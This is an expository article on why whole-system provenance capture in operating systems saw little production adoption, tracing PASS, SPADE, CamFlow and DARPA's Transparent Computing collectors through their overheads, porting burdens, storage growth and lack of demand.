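# Why whole-system provenance capture saw little production adoption

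## Whole-system provenance and the reasons given for its low adoption

In computing, provenance is a record of where data came from and what acted on it. Whole-system provenance is captured by the operating system for every process (a running program), file, network connection and other object under its control. Applications need no changes, because a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file or sends a message.

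Researchers have been building collectors, the software that captures these events on a machine, since about 2005. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) described an early one, PASS, a storage system that recorded its own history. The later collectors Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow capture provenance through security hooks in the Linux kernel. Proposed uses include investigating break-ins, reproducing scientific results and checking that a company handles personal data as the law requires. Few organisations outside research run such a collector. The people who built them have tried several times to explain why, and their answers differ.

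### A small provenance graph

A provenance graph is a directed graph whose nodes are processes and data objects and whose edges are the operations that link them. Take a payroll script that reads one file, salaries.csv, and writes a second, summary.txt. A mail program then reads summary.txt and sends it over a socket, the kernel object through which a program exchanges data with the network. The graph has five nodes and four edges:

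socket → mail program → summary.txt → payroll script → salaries.csv

Each arrow means "depends on", so the arrows run against the flow of the data, as is the convention in PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's data model and the field's common notation.

Suppose a security analyst notices the connection and wants to know where the data sent over it came from. This is a backward question, so she starts at the socket and follows the arrows. The mail program sent the data after reading summary.txt, which the payroll script wrote after reading salaries.csv. A forward question asks what a file has affected. If salaries.csv turns out to contain errors, she can go against the arrows from that file to the script, the summary, the mail program and the socket, and see that a wrong figure may already have left the machine.

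If each object has only one node, the graph develops a cycle when data flows back to an object it came from. Suppose the script writes the summary and then adds a line to salaries.csv with the date of the run. The script and salaries.csv now depend on each other, and the graph no longer shows whether the summary came from the file before or after the new line was added. Collectors avoid this by giving each object a new node for each state. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) explains that in CamFlow, any information that flows into an object starts a new version of it. The script is at version 1 before it reads the file and at version 2 afterwards. Version 2 of the script depends on version 1 of salaries.csv, and version 2 of salaries.csv depends on version 2 of the script. Each new node points only to nodes that already existed, so the graph has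 no cycles.

A version in this sense is a node in the graph, not a saved copy of the contents. *A Primer on Provenance* (Carata, Akoush and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of editing a file under PASS. The record shows which program made the edit and how many bytes it wrote, but nobody can recover the old text from it.

Operating-system capture is also coarse. The collector can record a process's reads and writes because the kernel handles them, but it has no record of what the program does with the data in between. If the payroll script had also read holidays.csv before writing the summary, the graph would show the summary depending on both files, even if no data from holidays.csv went into it. Every output appears to depend on everything the process has read so far. Carata and colleagues call this the n-by-m problem, after a program that reads n files and writes m. If a program reads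 200 files and then writes 50, the graph implies 10,000 dependencies, of which perhaps a few dozen are real. Even a Python script that only copies one file to another first loads its modules from disk, so the copy appears to depend on all of them.

In programs that run for weeks, such as browsers and servers, false links accumulate with each new input. Security researchers call this dependency explosion, as Inam, Chen and colleagues note in *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field. Shared memory adds to the problem because two processes that have mapped the same region can exchange data without further calls to the kernel. CamFlow's designers therefore chose to assume that whatever enters or leaves either process also enters or leaves the region. A tool can track dependencies more precisely by following data through a program's individual instructions, but this takes a lot of time and storage. Developers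 can also make the program report its own dependencies, but this requires changing the program and maintaining the added code.

*Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) uses an invented break-in to show why it is worth capturing the whole system even though so much of the result is noise. A worm infects the PHP program on Alice's web server and starts a background process that occasionally connects to the attacker's machine. Alice notices the connections and traces one back to the compromised thread in her web server, then follows the trail forward to the altered PHP program and everything it did. The background process need not have written any files, so a collector that kept only the ancestry of files could have omitted it and left Alice with no trail to follow. Capture also has to begin before the first ordinary program starts, or some paths in the graph will lead nowhere.

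### Logs and graphs

Most operating systems come with a facility for logging security events. Linux Audit, the standard one on Linux, can log system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel. For the payroll example, the log would hold four relevant lines among many thousands: the script read salaries.csv, the script wrote summary.txt, the mail program read summary.txt, and the mail program wrote to the socket. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) write each event as a triple of subject, operation and object in *Are we there yet?*.

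A provenance graph can hold exactly the same events as the flat log, but software has already linked them. Bates and Hassan describe a provenance-aware system as taking in single audit events and building the dependency graph from them step by step. An analyst with only the flat log has to link the events herself, starting from the socket and searching for the process that wrote to it, then for everything that process had read before, then for whatever wrote each of those files. In a relational database, each step requires another join over a growing list of records, work that Inam and colleagues call tedious and error-prone.

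Provenance can be built from logs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) examined eight provenance systems, four of which build their graphs from Linux Audit. But an organisation that only keeps audit logs has not adopted provenance.

### What counts as production adoption

Production adoption means routine use on working machines by an organisation that did not build the system for research. This excludes laboratories that run their own collectors and laboratories that borrow one for an experiment, as a group in Santa Cruz did when it used CamFlow's graphs to look for points of failure in a distributed storage system.

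Monitoring agents such as Sysdig and Tetragon come close to whole-system provenance capture. They record kernel events through eBPF, a way to run small, verified programs inside an unmodified Linux kernel. Houssel and colleagues describe such agents as widely adopted, but people use them for limited periods, to debug or to respond to an incident. The agents do not build provenance graphs over long periods, so they are not cases of whole-system provenance. Their adoption does show that organisations will accept event capture in the kernel.

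Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on computers and raise security alarms, are harder to classify. Some of them, known as P-EDR, link events and alarms through a provenance graph. Two of the ten managers Dong and colleagues interviewed worked at Chinese companies, ByteDance and Meituan, that were already using P-EDR as customers. These companies had adopted the graph in production, but that doesn't show whether the underlying collectors cover the whole system. Dong and colleagues also report that provenance-based techniques were not widely used in commercial EDR.

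Houssel and colleagues found in 2026 that seven of the eight research systems they examined were no longer maintained. The exception was SPADE, one of those built on Linux Audit. A team can maintain software that nobody else runs, so maintenance doesn't show adoption, but an organisation has little reason to put an abandoned collector on its servers.

### The reasons

The best-known list of reasons is in the 2017 CamFlow paper. Pasquier and colleagues wrote that none of the earlier whole-system collectors had been widely adopted, and that each had at least one of four faults: it imposed too much overhead, it depended on a long-outdated kernel and was hard to port, it generated too much data, or it was designed for a single system. They were offering CamFlow as a replacement that remedied all four, but they also had first-hand knowledge of earlier collectors. Two of them had worked on PASS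 and LPM, had struggled to keep up with new operating system releases, and had eventually declared the code unmaintainable.

Runtime overhead is the extra time a workload takes when capture is on, as a percentage of its time without capture. A job that takes 100 seconds normally and 112 seconds with capture has an overhead of 12 percent. A company that rents its servers pays for that extra time on every machine, every day, for a record it may seldom consult. Benchmarks cannot settle how much overhead users will accept, and opinions have varied even within the same circle of researchers. Carata and colleagues reported 1 to 23 percent for the second version of PASS on realistic workloads and did not consider this prohibitive. Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist who worked on PASS, co-authored both that article and the 2017 paper that put overhead first on its list.

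Linux developers change the kernel's internal interfaces from release to release, so anyone who maintains kernel code outside the official Linux source has to port it each time. An organisation that depends on a provenance collector built this way must wait for the port or stay on an old kernel without later security fixes. If this was the main obstacle to adoption, a collector that was easy to port should have found users.

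Whole-system provenance capture produces large volumes of data. Pasquier and colleagues write that the provenance "can ultimately dwarf the 'primary' data". Because a provenance graph is a history, it grows for as long as the machine runs. Even a modest distributed system can produce several thousand graph elements per second on each machine. At 3,000 a second, one machine produces more than a billion in four days. Inam and colleagues add that companies often delete their logs within days because of the volume, sometimes before anyone has detected the intrusion that the logs would have explained.

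When the 2017 paper refers to design for a single system, it appears to mean a single machine, since it proposes easier integration of provenance across distributed systems as the remedy. In the payroll example, the record stops at the socket. Extending it to the receiving machine requires a collector there too, and both collectors have to identify the same network packets in a way that lets someone match them. Most large services run on many machines, so operators couldn't answer many of their questions from records that each stop at the edge of one machine.

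Bates, Butler and Moyer (2014) had earlier blamed the research community, in *Linux Provenance Modules*, for not agreeing on a general solution. They argued that different groups captured different things at different layers of the machine, which duplicated effort and slowed development. They too called excessive storage a major obstacle.

In 2019 three of the CamFlow authors, Pasquier, Eyers and Seltzer, gave a different explanation in *From Here to Provtopia*. They wrote that capture mechanisms existed and were efficient in time and storage, that research-quality prototypes were available, and that "the only missing piece is a compelling application" to convince organisations. In two years the explanation had shifted from the overhead of provenance to a lack of demand for it. Both can be true, because a strong enough use would justify a good deal of overhead, but they make different predictions.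 If overhead was the obstacle, more efficient collectors should have spread. If the obstacle was a lack of demand, more efficient collectors would have changed little, and adoption should appear first wherever somebody has a pressing question that only provenance can answer.

The word "only" in the 2019 statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Pasquier, Eyers and Seltzer also said that they knew of no large-scale deployment that had tested storing complete graphs, and that the explanations provenance systems gave users were crude, consisting of several graphs with the differences highlighted or metrics with no intuitive meaning.

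That last complaint is about usability, which the 2017 list leaves out. A later paper from the CamFlow group, *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), divides the traditional design into five layers: capture, collection (moving the records to where someone needs them), storage, query and analysis. The four faults listed in 2017 are mostly in the first three layers. Complaints about query and analysis are just as old. In 2014, Carata and colleagues counted querying and visualisation among the unsolved problems. They pointed out that even small provenance graphs can contain thousands of nodes, and that users ask questions the designers did not foresee.

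Slow queries are a further difficulty. An investigator's search can jump from a connection made today to a file written months ago, and general-purpose databases perform poorly on such searches. Inam and colleagues cite relatively simple queries that took days to return. An analyst responding to an attack cannot wait that long, however complete the graph is, so poor query tools may partly explain why no compelling application had appeared by 2019.

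## PASS, a storage system that recorded its own history

Margo Seltzer's research group at Harvard developed PASS. Seltzer, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues first described it in a 2005 technical report, which predicted that within ten years "all storage systems will be expected to be provenance-aware". Astronomers' image files already had room for provenance in their headers, and GenePattern, an analysis environment for biologists, kept a database of how each of its output files was produced. But GenePattern recorded nothing about work done on a file elsewhere, and a separate database could stop matching the files it described. The storage system handles every file, whichever program wrote it, so the Harvard group wanted it to record their history as well.

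### An hour with a biologist

Once the group had a working prototype, they looked for a scientist who had never heard of PASS and found one, whom they call Suzy, in their university's computational genomics laboratory. She studied gene expression in a fish and used BLAST, a program that searches for similar genetic sequences. Her work produced hundreds of output files, each from a different combination of parameters, and most were dead ends. She kept track of them with file names and sometimes a laboratory notebook.

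Suzy tried PASS for about an hour. She could use her normal tools, and PASS recorded everything except a final stage that ran on a remote machine. She found PASS most useful for printing a script of the commands that had produced a file, with all their parameters. She also wanted to search her files by parameter and to attach notes on why she had chosen certain settings and why some experiments had failed, but the prototype could do neither. Then she asked when she could install PASS for full-time use.

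Seltzer and colleagues called this a powerful validation, but acknowledged that it was one user's experience. An hour's trial can't show whether people would keep such a system running for years. Her request for notes also points to a limit of the approach, because an operating system can record which settings a scientist used, but the scientist has to write down the reasons.

### How PASS recorded a command

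In 2006 Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues explained the system with a single command, sort a > b, which sorts the lines of file a and puts the result in file b. Their modified Linux kernel intercepted the system calls that the command made and turned them into provenance records:

1. The shell starts a new process and opens b as its output.
2. The process loads the sort program. PASS notes the program, the command line, the environment variables, the process number, the kernel version and the loaded kernel modules, and attaches these records to the process.
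3. The process reads a. PASS adds a record that a is an input of the process.
4. The process writes to b. PASS attaches a record to b that the process is an input of b.
5. The process closes both files, and PASS writes the provenance of b to disk.

The process ends when the command finishes, so PASS copies the process's records into those of file b. File a is still on the disk, so PASS only needs to refer to it, using a number that identifies one version of one file. PASS never reuses these numbers and keeps a file's history even after someone deletes the file, because other files may have been derived from it.

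PASS kept the provenance records on the same disk as the data. Its file system, PASTA, sat on top of an ordinary Linux file system and wrote the records to Berkeley DB, a small database engine running inside the kernel. To save space, PASS dropped duplicate records. A program reads a large file in many small pieces, but one record is enough to show the dependency. In a genomics test from 2005, PASS made 160 records, while a system that logged every call would have made 28,499.

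The kernel tracked every process, since any of them might later write to a PASS disk. It saved a process's history only if the process was an ancestor of a stored file, and the 2006 version did not yet track data arriving over the network. PASS therefore recorded less than the later whole-system collectors, and could have missed the background process in Hi-Fi's hypothetical break-in.

The record could still hold more than users wanted. The team was baffled to find /bin/mount, a program for attaching disks, among the ancestors of files they had only sorted. It was there because the standard C library often reads a table of attached disks, which mount updates. The dependency was real and useful to a system designer, but it was a distraction for anyone else. The team wrote a small tool to prune such branches.

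Deciding when to start a new version of a file was harder. If `b` already exists, `sort a > b` empties it first, and PASS has to start a new version so that the new contents don't inherit the history of the old. Otherwise, PASS normally started one only when the last program using a file closed it, or when a program forced the file's contents to disk. Starting one for every write would have been simple but would have produced far too many versions.

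With so few versions, dependencies could form cycles. Suppose process P reads a, process Q reads b, P writes to b and Q writes to a, all before either file is closed. Then Q depends on b, b on P, P on a, and a on Q. PASS kept the graph of current dependencies in memory and checked it before adding each record. When a record would have completed a cycle, PASS started new versions of the processes involved and merged them into one node, which inherited all their provenance. The files in the cycle became descendants of the merged node.

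Merging P and Q avoided creating many new file versions when programs passed data in circles, but PASS could no longer distinguish what P did from what Q did. Merging was also the largest single source of errors in the system. The second version of PASS dropped merging and the global graph. It used a more conservative rule, based on each object's own dependencies, to decide when to start a new version.

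### Layers above the system calls

*Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) describes this second version, PASSv2. By then the group had concluded that system calls alone miss much of what users want to know. One of their examples came from engineers at Iowa State University, who had run about 400 experiments on how cracks heat up under vibration. The Python script that plotted the results opened all the data files to decide which experiments belonged in a plot, so a record of system calls showed every plot depending on every experiment, which is the n-by-m problem again.

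The opposite failure occurs when only the application keeps a record. Suppose a scientist runs an analysis on Monday, a colleague changes an input file on the server on Tuesday, and the analysis gives a different result on Wednesday. Kepler, a program for running scientific workflows, would record two identical runs, because nothing inside Kepler changed. PASS would record that the input was different, but not whether it had contributed to the output. By combining the two records, the scientist can trace the difference to the changed file.

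The group pointed out that matching the records by name afterwards would not be enough, because an object in one layer may have no clear name in another. A data set in Kepler may be hundreds of files on disk, and a browser session isn't a file at all. PASSv2 therefore let programs pass provenance to the kernel together with their data, through six calls. One creates an object for something outside the file system, such as a browser session. Another writes data to a file along with records of where the data came from. A third reads a file and identifies the exact version it read, so that the program can refer to that version in its own records.

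The group connected four kinds of software in this way:

- Kepler already reported its steps internally, so the group could translate most of them into PASS records with little effort. They also had to change the parts that open and close files.
- In links, a text-only web browser, they recorded the pages a user had visited before a download and the address of the file itself. PASSv2 kept this history attached when the user renamed or copied the file.
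- For Python, they wrapped functions and objects in code that recorded inputs and outputs. The wrappers missed data that passed through the language's built-in operators, such as addition. Catching those would have meant modifying the Python interpreter.
- For NFS, the standard Unix protocol for shared network storage, they added operations that carried provenance to the server with the data. Two clients may use the same two servers, so both ends had to check for cycles.

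Firefox was much harder to adapt than links. It handles page loads and bookmarks in one part of the program and file writes in another, and connecting the two required significant re-engineering. PASS was originally meant to work without changes to applications. PASSv2 offered more useful answers, but only if developers changed each application, and they had little reason to do so while hardly anyone ran PASS.

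### Time and space overheads

The table gives the runtime overhead and the extra disk space for the main tests on local disks. The group ran the 2006 tests on a 500 MHz Pentium III and the 2009 tests on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 with a newer kernel, so small differences between the two versions mean little.

| Workload | PASS 2006, time | PASS 2006, space | PASSv2 2009, time | PASSv2 2009, space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
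| Creating 2,500 small files | 232% | 17% | – | – |
| Writing a 100 MB file in sequence | 15% | almost none | – | – |
| Building the Linux kernel | 10.5% | 11% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Simulated mail server | – | – | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| Applying a series of source-code patches | – | – | 23.1% | 3.4% |
| BLAST protein comparison | about 2% | – | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Kepler workflow | – | – | 1.4% | 14.2% |

The small-file test slowed down by far the most. Creating the files took 3.02 seconds instead of 0.91, and overwriting them was also more than twice as slow. The group argued that the absolute times were tiny and that the test was unusually hard on PASS. That is a fair argument for a biologist's work, but less so for a server that handles small files all day. In the patch test, the disk had to keep moving between the provenance and the many small changes to files and directories. BLAST and Kepler spend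 most of their time computing, so capture hardly slowed them.

The Kepler row is the best measure of the overhead of layering because it includes the application's own records. The Kepler test took 1.4 percent longer on a local disk and 2.5 percent longer with the files on a network server. Over the network, the mail-server test slowed by 16.8 percent, nearly all of it because the provenance file system was stacked on top of another one. The paper gives an overhead of 11.0 percent for the kernel build over the network, but that figure is doubtful because the times printed beside it, 3,320 and 3,353 seconds, differ by 1 percent.

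The disk-space figures are weaker evidence than the timings, because none of these tests ran long enough to show how the records would grow over months of use. In 2006 the group built a kernel, changed about half of the files and built it again, and the provenance grew from 44 to 61 MB. PASS could add to its databases but not prune them, a limitation its designers called "dangerous, wasteful, and not viable in the long-term".

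### Porting to new kernels

The first PASS collector had only about 5,100 lines of code, but the system changed many parts of Linux. In 2017, Pasquier and colleagues compared the last available PASS code with the standard kernel of the same version and found changes to 87 existing files, any of which might need porting at the next release. They called the system unmaintainable "almost from day one".

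The second version of PASS took more than two years and several dozen person-months to build, including a move from Linux 2.4.29 to 2.6.23. The builders estimated that a third of the effort went into new features, a third into redesigning how PASS interacted with the kernel, and a third into moving to the new kernel release. If the total was 36 person-months, that move took 12.

In 2019 Pasquier and colleagues estimated that porting took hundreds of person-hours for each new operating-system release, and wrote that PASS fell out of use as the version of Linux it ran on aged. Three hundred hours is about two months of full-time work, after which a university group has the same system and nothing new to publish.

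The builders' 2017 paper says that PASS was never ported to newer kernels, but they seem to have ported it at least once more after the 2009 tests. Those tests ran on Linux 2.6.23, and the last code the builders had was for 2.6.27.

Both accounts come from people promoting CamFlow, who had a reason to stress its predecessor's faults, but the complaint is older than CamFlow. In *Collecting Provenance via the Xen Hypervisor* (2011), Macko, Chiarini and Seltzer called PASS "reasonably efficient" but considered its continued evolution unsustainable, because developers had to merge PASS's changes into every new kernel and test them again. An error could leave users with false records or a crashed machine after a routine upgrade. The stacked file system was particularly fragile because it relied on internal interfaces that changed often. It also made the system disk hard to record, especially early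 in the boot process.

Macko and colleagues proposed moving capture out of Linux and into Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). Xen changed more slowly than Linux, and cloud companies such as Amazon already used it. In the slides for their talk, they said they needed a method that was easier to maintain, more portable and "more likely to be adopted". They did not list speed as a reason for the move, and they named the new design's possible performance impact as a challenge. They thought the hypervisor was the only viable long-term approach, but the collectors that followed used the kernel's own security hooks. By 2024 the PASS source code was no longer available.

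### Users, and a forecast for 2019

The users described in the group's papers were scientists in contact with the group. The 2005 report announced trial versions for several laboratories at Harvard. A year later PASS had gone to "a few early adopters" and was not yet in heavy use. One of them was a computational biologist who regularly compared the proteins of two species of bacteria and, when she was satisfied with the result, had PASS generate the script that produced it. The 2009 paper describes new capabilities but does not give the number of installations.

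The Iowa State engineers came closest to being outside users. They supplied a real problem, and a colleague had already written Python wrappers to track which files a script used. But the 2009 paper presents their case as a demonstration of layering and does not show that they used PASSv2 in their daily work. Researchers at Stony Brook University also used the PASS indexing program, but as a benchmark for their own system, Story Book, rather than in production. According to ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, they found the PASS program 3.5 times as fast, although it had the advantage of data that was already compressed.

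IBM and Network Appliance, a maker of storage systems, sponsored the 2006 work. Companies like these could have made the 2005 prediction come true, but the 2009 and 2011 papers mention no product from either.

Seltzer remained optimistic, at least in public. In February 2009 she gave a talk in San Francisco set ten years in the future, *The State of Provenance in 2019*. The summary in *;login:* begins by imagining a world where provenance is everywhere, and is secure, mandatory and globally searchable. All web browsers and major programming languages collect it. It has helped solve the problem of viruses, and email provenance has ended spam.

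The talk was partly playful, and so were some of the replies. One listener imagined a black market in old computers without provenance, and another imagined a "provenance-free Finland". Others worried about surveillance and the loss of anonymity online. Seltzer agreed that people could misuse provenance, but thought proper security settings would keep the risk small.

Her imagined history also explains why provenance capture is adopted. Overhead stops mattering because storage becomes almost free and processors have hundreds of cores, some of which can be dedicated to collecting provenance. Demand grows after the financial crisis, when the government passes a law in 2010 that makes companies prove more about how they comply with regulations. Industry then joins in. The summary doesn't mention the work of keeping a collector running on new kernels, which her own group would call unsustainable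 two years later.

By 2005 the group already hoped that regulation would encourage adoption, and it suggested PASS for the records that companies must keep under Sarbanes-Oxley, an American law on corporate accounting. In 2019, Seltzer and her co-authors pointed to the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, but they still described a world with provenance everywhere as a vision, so companies had evidently found other ways to satisfy their regulators.

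### Speed, porting and demand

Overhead is a poor explanation for PASS's limited adoption. The scientists it was built for saw an overhead of only a percent or two on their BLAST runs, and the group reported that its users were satisfied. Pasquier and colleagues later measured CamFlow's performance as the same order of magnitude as that of PASS, so the successor they considered practical was not dramatically faster. This evidence is limited because the known users mostly ran long computations, which capture slows least. A company with busy mail servers or developers' machines might have objected to an overhead of 11 to 23 percent, but there is no sign that any such company tried PASS.

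Porting explains much better why the project ended, and it probably also limited who could start using PASS. The group built the first prototype on Red Hat 7.3 and Linux 2.4 because two groups of early users ran their tools on them. A laboratory with a different kernel had to change its system or wait for a port. Suzy wanted to install PASS full-time, which would have tied her to an ageing version of Linux.

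But one or two engineers could probably have done the porting and kept PASS up to date, a small expense for a storage company that expected customers to ask for provenance. No company took on the work, which suggests that companies saw little demand. The biologists who liked the script generator were too few to make a market, and many scientists already handled the same problem, if badly, with file names and notebooks.

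The 2006 PASS prototype also had no access controls for provenance, because its first users did not need them, and in 2009 the group was still treating them as a separate research problem. Provenance can be more sensitive than the data it describes. An employee may read her performance review, for instance, but should not learn which colleagues contributed to it. Without access controls, PASS was suitable for a laboratory whose members trusted one another, but not for a company's shared file server.

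## SPADE and DARPA's Transparent Computing programme

PASS depended on a modified Linux kernel that its builders could not keep up to date. SPADE leaves most of the capture to tools that others already maintain. It is middleware that takes in events from those tools, turns them into one provenance graph and passes the graph to a database. If organisations avoided whole-system provenance because of the work of porting, SPADE should have been adopted much more widely than PASS.

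Gehani and Tariq write in *SPADE* (2012) that the project grew out of a 2006 conversation with a member of BaBar, a particle-physics experiment. More than 500 physicists and engineers worked on BaBar, processing its data on computer clusters at many institutions. The file systems they used recorded little about a file's history beyond who created it and who last changed it. Gehani's group at SRI International, a research institute, started SPADE in 2008 to collect, certify and query the history of such data.

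In late 2009 NIGHTINGALE, a speech-technology project with experts from 15 universities and companies, began to use SPADE experimentally. SPADE's developers expected the researchers to plan their processing steps from the provenance of intermediate files, but the researchers used records from their own applications instead. The developers also wrongly expected that, with so many institutions involved, the project would want certified provenance. The researchers did use SPADE to find bottlenecks and to work out which code and data a new release depended on.

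### From events to a graph

The group redesigned SPADE in 2010 around a background program written in Java. Users can add or remove reporters that collect events, filters that rework them, and storage modules.

When a payroll script opens salaries.csv, Linux Audit logs the system call. SPADE's Linux reporter reads the log record and looks up the script's command line and owner in /proc, where Linux publishes details of running processes. It then produces a node for the script, a node for the file and an edge between them, which SPADE stores by default in Neo4j, a graph database. The first version of SPADE used a relational database, which limited how fast it could record events and required repeated joins to follow a path.

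Other reporters collect different kinds of event:

- FUSE is a Linux facility that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. Through it, SPADE can record every read and write under one chosen directory without monitoring file activity elsewhere.
- The compiler LLVM can add reporting code to a program's functions while it builds the program. With function calls in the graph, an analyst can often tell which file a web server sent to which visitor, which system calls alone do not show.
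- SRI scientists were processing mass-spectrometer data in MATLAB, a commercial program without public source code. For them the group wrote a reporter that accepts short text statements from any program, or from a person typing them in.

A filter can replace an uninterrupted run of reads with one record, or combine what two reporters recorded about the same process. As the graphs grew, the developers needed more than filters, and *Scaling SPADE to "Big Provenance"* (Gehani, Kazmi and Irshad, 2016) describes adapting the system to large data sets. SPADE gained modules that simplify a graph at query time, so that the full record can stay in the database.

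### What SPADE gained and lost by using existing sources

Linux vendors wrote the audit code to sell to US government agencies, which need an audit trail for a security certification called the Common Criteria. Apple had a similar system ported to Mac OS X for the same reason. SPADE could therefore rely on interfaces that changed little between releases and that companies had a commercial reason to maintain.

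The advantage is clearest on Windows. The group's first collection code worked on only one version of Windows. After the group replaced it with Process Monitor, an existing tool with its own signed driver, SPADE ran on every version released after 2000. Android's kernel had no audit code for ARM processors, so the group wrote a patch, which became part of the official Linux 3.3 kernel.

But SPADE can only record what its sources report. On Linux in 2012 this left several gaps:

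- SPADE did not log reads and writes, because logging them would have made the machine noticeably slower. It inferred them from the way a program opened a file, so a program that opened a file for writing and wrote nothing still looked like one of its authors.
- Linux Audit gave the remote address of a network connection but not the local one. A separate reporter filled the gap by repeatedly asking the operating system for its current connections, and it was likely to miss short ones.
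- Data that passed between processes through shared memory left no record.
- When events arrived faster than SPADE could process them, it lost some. The first version had avoided this by making the application wait until SPADE had recorded each event.

A scientist who wants to know which files went into a result can tolerate most of these gaps. They matter more in a security investigation because an attacker may need only one short connection.

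The overhead depended heavily on the source. Building the Apache web server took 53 percent longer on Windows, but less than 10 percent longer on Mac OS X and less than 5 percent longer on Linux. A running Apache server handled 9 percent fewer requests on Windows and 12 percent fewer on the other two systems. BLAST, the genetics program that PASSv2 had slowed by 0.7 percent, ran 12 percent slower with SPADE on Linux. The machines and data differed, so the comparison is rough, but using existing sources did not reduce the overhead of capture.

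### Three capture methods on UnixBench

*Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* (Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of supplying SPADE with events on a Linux machine. The first used strace, a debugging tool that reports a program's system calls. The second, LLVMTrace, used reporting code that the compiler added to the program. The third, DataTracker, followed data through a program's individual instructions as it ran, so it could identify which bytes of the input reached the output.

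The benchmark was UnixBench, an old suite that times basic operations such as copying files and starting processes. The researchers ran it without capture and then with each method, always with the same SPADE storage module. The table shows how many times as long each operation took with capture, so 1 means no change.

| Operation | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a file in 256-byte pieces | 36 | 1.3 | 33 |
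| Copying a file in 4,096-byte pieces | 18 | 0.9 | 80 |
| Passing data through a pipe | 59 | 1.1 | 29 |
| Replacing a process with a new program | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2,857 |
| Creating a process | 2.3 | 5,376 | 617 |
| Running a shell script | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1,468 |
| Making a minimal system call | 136 | 1.6 | 64 |
| Overall score, ten tests | 14 | 2.8 | 157 |

The strace method gave the coarsest record but was far from the fastest, because strace stops the program twice for every system call. UnixBench makes unusually many system calls, so most real programs would slow down less. LLVMTrace did badly only at creating processes. Without that test, its average slowdown is about 1.2×, but it requires recompiling every program from source and does not record what happens inside shared libraries. DataTracker is far too slow for everyday use.

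None of the three is a good way to record a whole machine permanently. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues, who included Gehani, recommended system-call tracing where quick deployment matters. For a permanent installation, they suggested that a collector such as Hi-Fi or LPM might be worth the effort of deploying. They did not test SPADE's Linux Audit reporter, the one that covers the whole system.

### Why Linux Audit is slow

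Ma, Zhang and Xu, in *ProTracer* (2016), found that Linux Audit could slow a system by up to 40 percent, and by 43 percent in one experiment. They attributed this to its design, in which every system call goes through filters in the kernel, even when no record of it is wanted, while the program waits. The kernel then sends the records to the audit software over netlink, a slow channel. When the audit software writes them to a log file, it makes more system calls, which are handled the same way.

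The highest figures came from server benchmarks that load the machine more heavily than ordinary use does. SPADE's 2012 Linux figures were much lower, probably in part because it left out reads and writes.

The size of the logs is also a problem. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which audit logging easily produced gigabytes per host per day. Their own test simulated five users for a day each, including a student preparing for an exam and someone running a small web server. BEEP, an earlier tool built on Linux Audit, produced between 0.6 and 1.7 GB per user. The web server's log reached about 158 GB over three months.

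ProTracer replaced Linux Audit with a small kernel module that copies events into a memory buffer and lets the program continue. A separate process reads the buffer and writes a log entry only when a program outputs data, for example by saving a file or sending something over the network. The average log shrank to 13 MB a day, and the overhead on servers stayed below 7 percent. But its kernel module was out-of-tree code, so an organisation that chose ProTracer for its speed would have taken on the porting work that SPADE was meant to avoid.

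### DARPA's staged attacks

SPADE also became part of Transparent Computing, a much larger programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aimed to detect advanced persistent threats (APTs) by collecting provenance. An APT is an attacker who moves through an organisation's computers in many separate steps, sometimes over months. Each step may look harmless by itself, but a provenance graph might connect them.

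Several teams built collectors for systems including Linux, FreeBSD, Android and Windows. Other teams analysed the collectors' output and tried to detect attacks as they happened. A group at the contractor Raytheon BBN defined a shared data format, the Common Data Model, which went through 20 versions between 2015 and 2019, according to Gehani's retrospective talk *SPADE* (2022). An independent red team played the attacker and broke into the monitored machines in a series of exercises.

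SRI and its university partners built a Linux collector called TRACE on top of SPADE. In *TRACE*, Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) describe four years of work and five exercises that tested the collector. They thought earlier provenance systems had not spread because those systems were intractable and imprecise at scale. The exercises were a harder test than most academic evaluations because the developers did not control the attacks and could not keep adjusting the system until it passed.

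One of TRACE's two main additions to SPADE was to divide a program's run into units, which reduces dependency explosion. Most servers, browsers and mail programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request after another, and a unit is one pass through that loop. If a mail program has opened 200 messages and saves an attachment, ordinary capture links the attachment to all 200. With units, the graph can link it to the message the program was handling at the time.

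Units that run in different threads may pass work to each other through shared memory, so TRACE also needed code inside the program to report those links. The team used automated analysis to find where the code belonged in Firefox and insert it. SPADE's Linux reporter works with unmodified programs, but TRACE could make these finer distinctions only for programs that somebody had instrumented.

The other addition connected the graphs of different machines. Each machine builds a node for a network connection from the connection's start time and the addresses and ports at both ends, so two machines independently produce the same node, and an analyst can join their graphs there. Because Linux Audit omits the local address, the team wrote a kernel module to supply it. Connecting the graphs addressed the single-machine limitation on the 2017 CamFlow list, but the module brought back some out-of-tree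 kernel code.

In one attack from the fourth exercise, the attackers took control of Firefox when it visited a malicious website. The browser downloaded a program library and gained administrator rights through a weakness that the organisers had planted. It then forced the machine's remote-login server to load the library, and the server sent files to the attackers. TRACE did not yet record ptrace, the system call that Firefox used to manipulate the server, but it recorded the server loading the library. Its data contained six of the attack's seven stages, and one analysis team found all six. The developers added ptrace for the next exercise, bringing the number of monitored system calls to 66, up from 47 at the start.

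The table gives the totals for each exercise. A stage is a step such as gaining access, downloading a program or sending out data.

| Exercise | Attacks | Stages | Stages in TRACE's data | Stages found by at least one team | Analysis teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | 30 | 26 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

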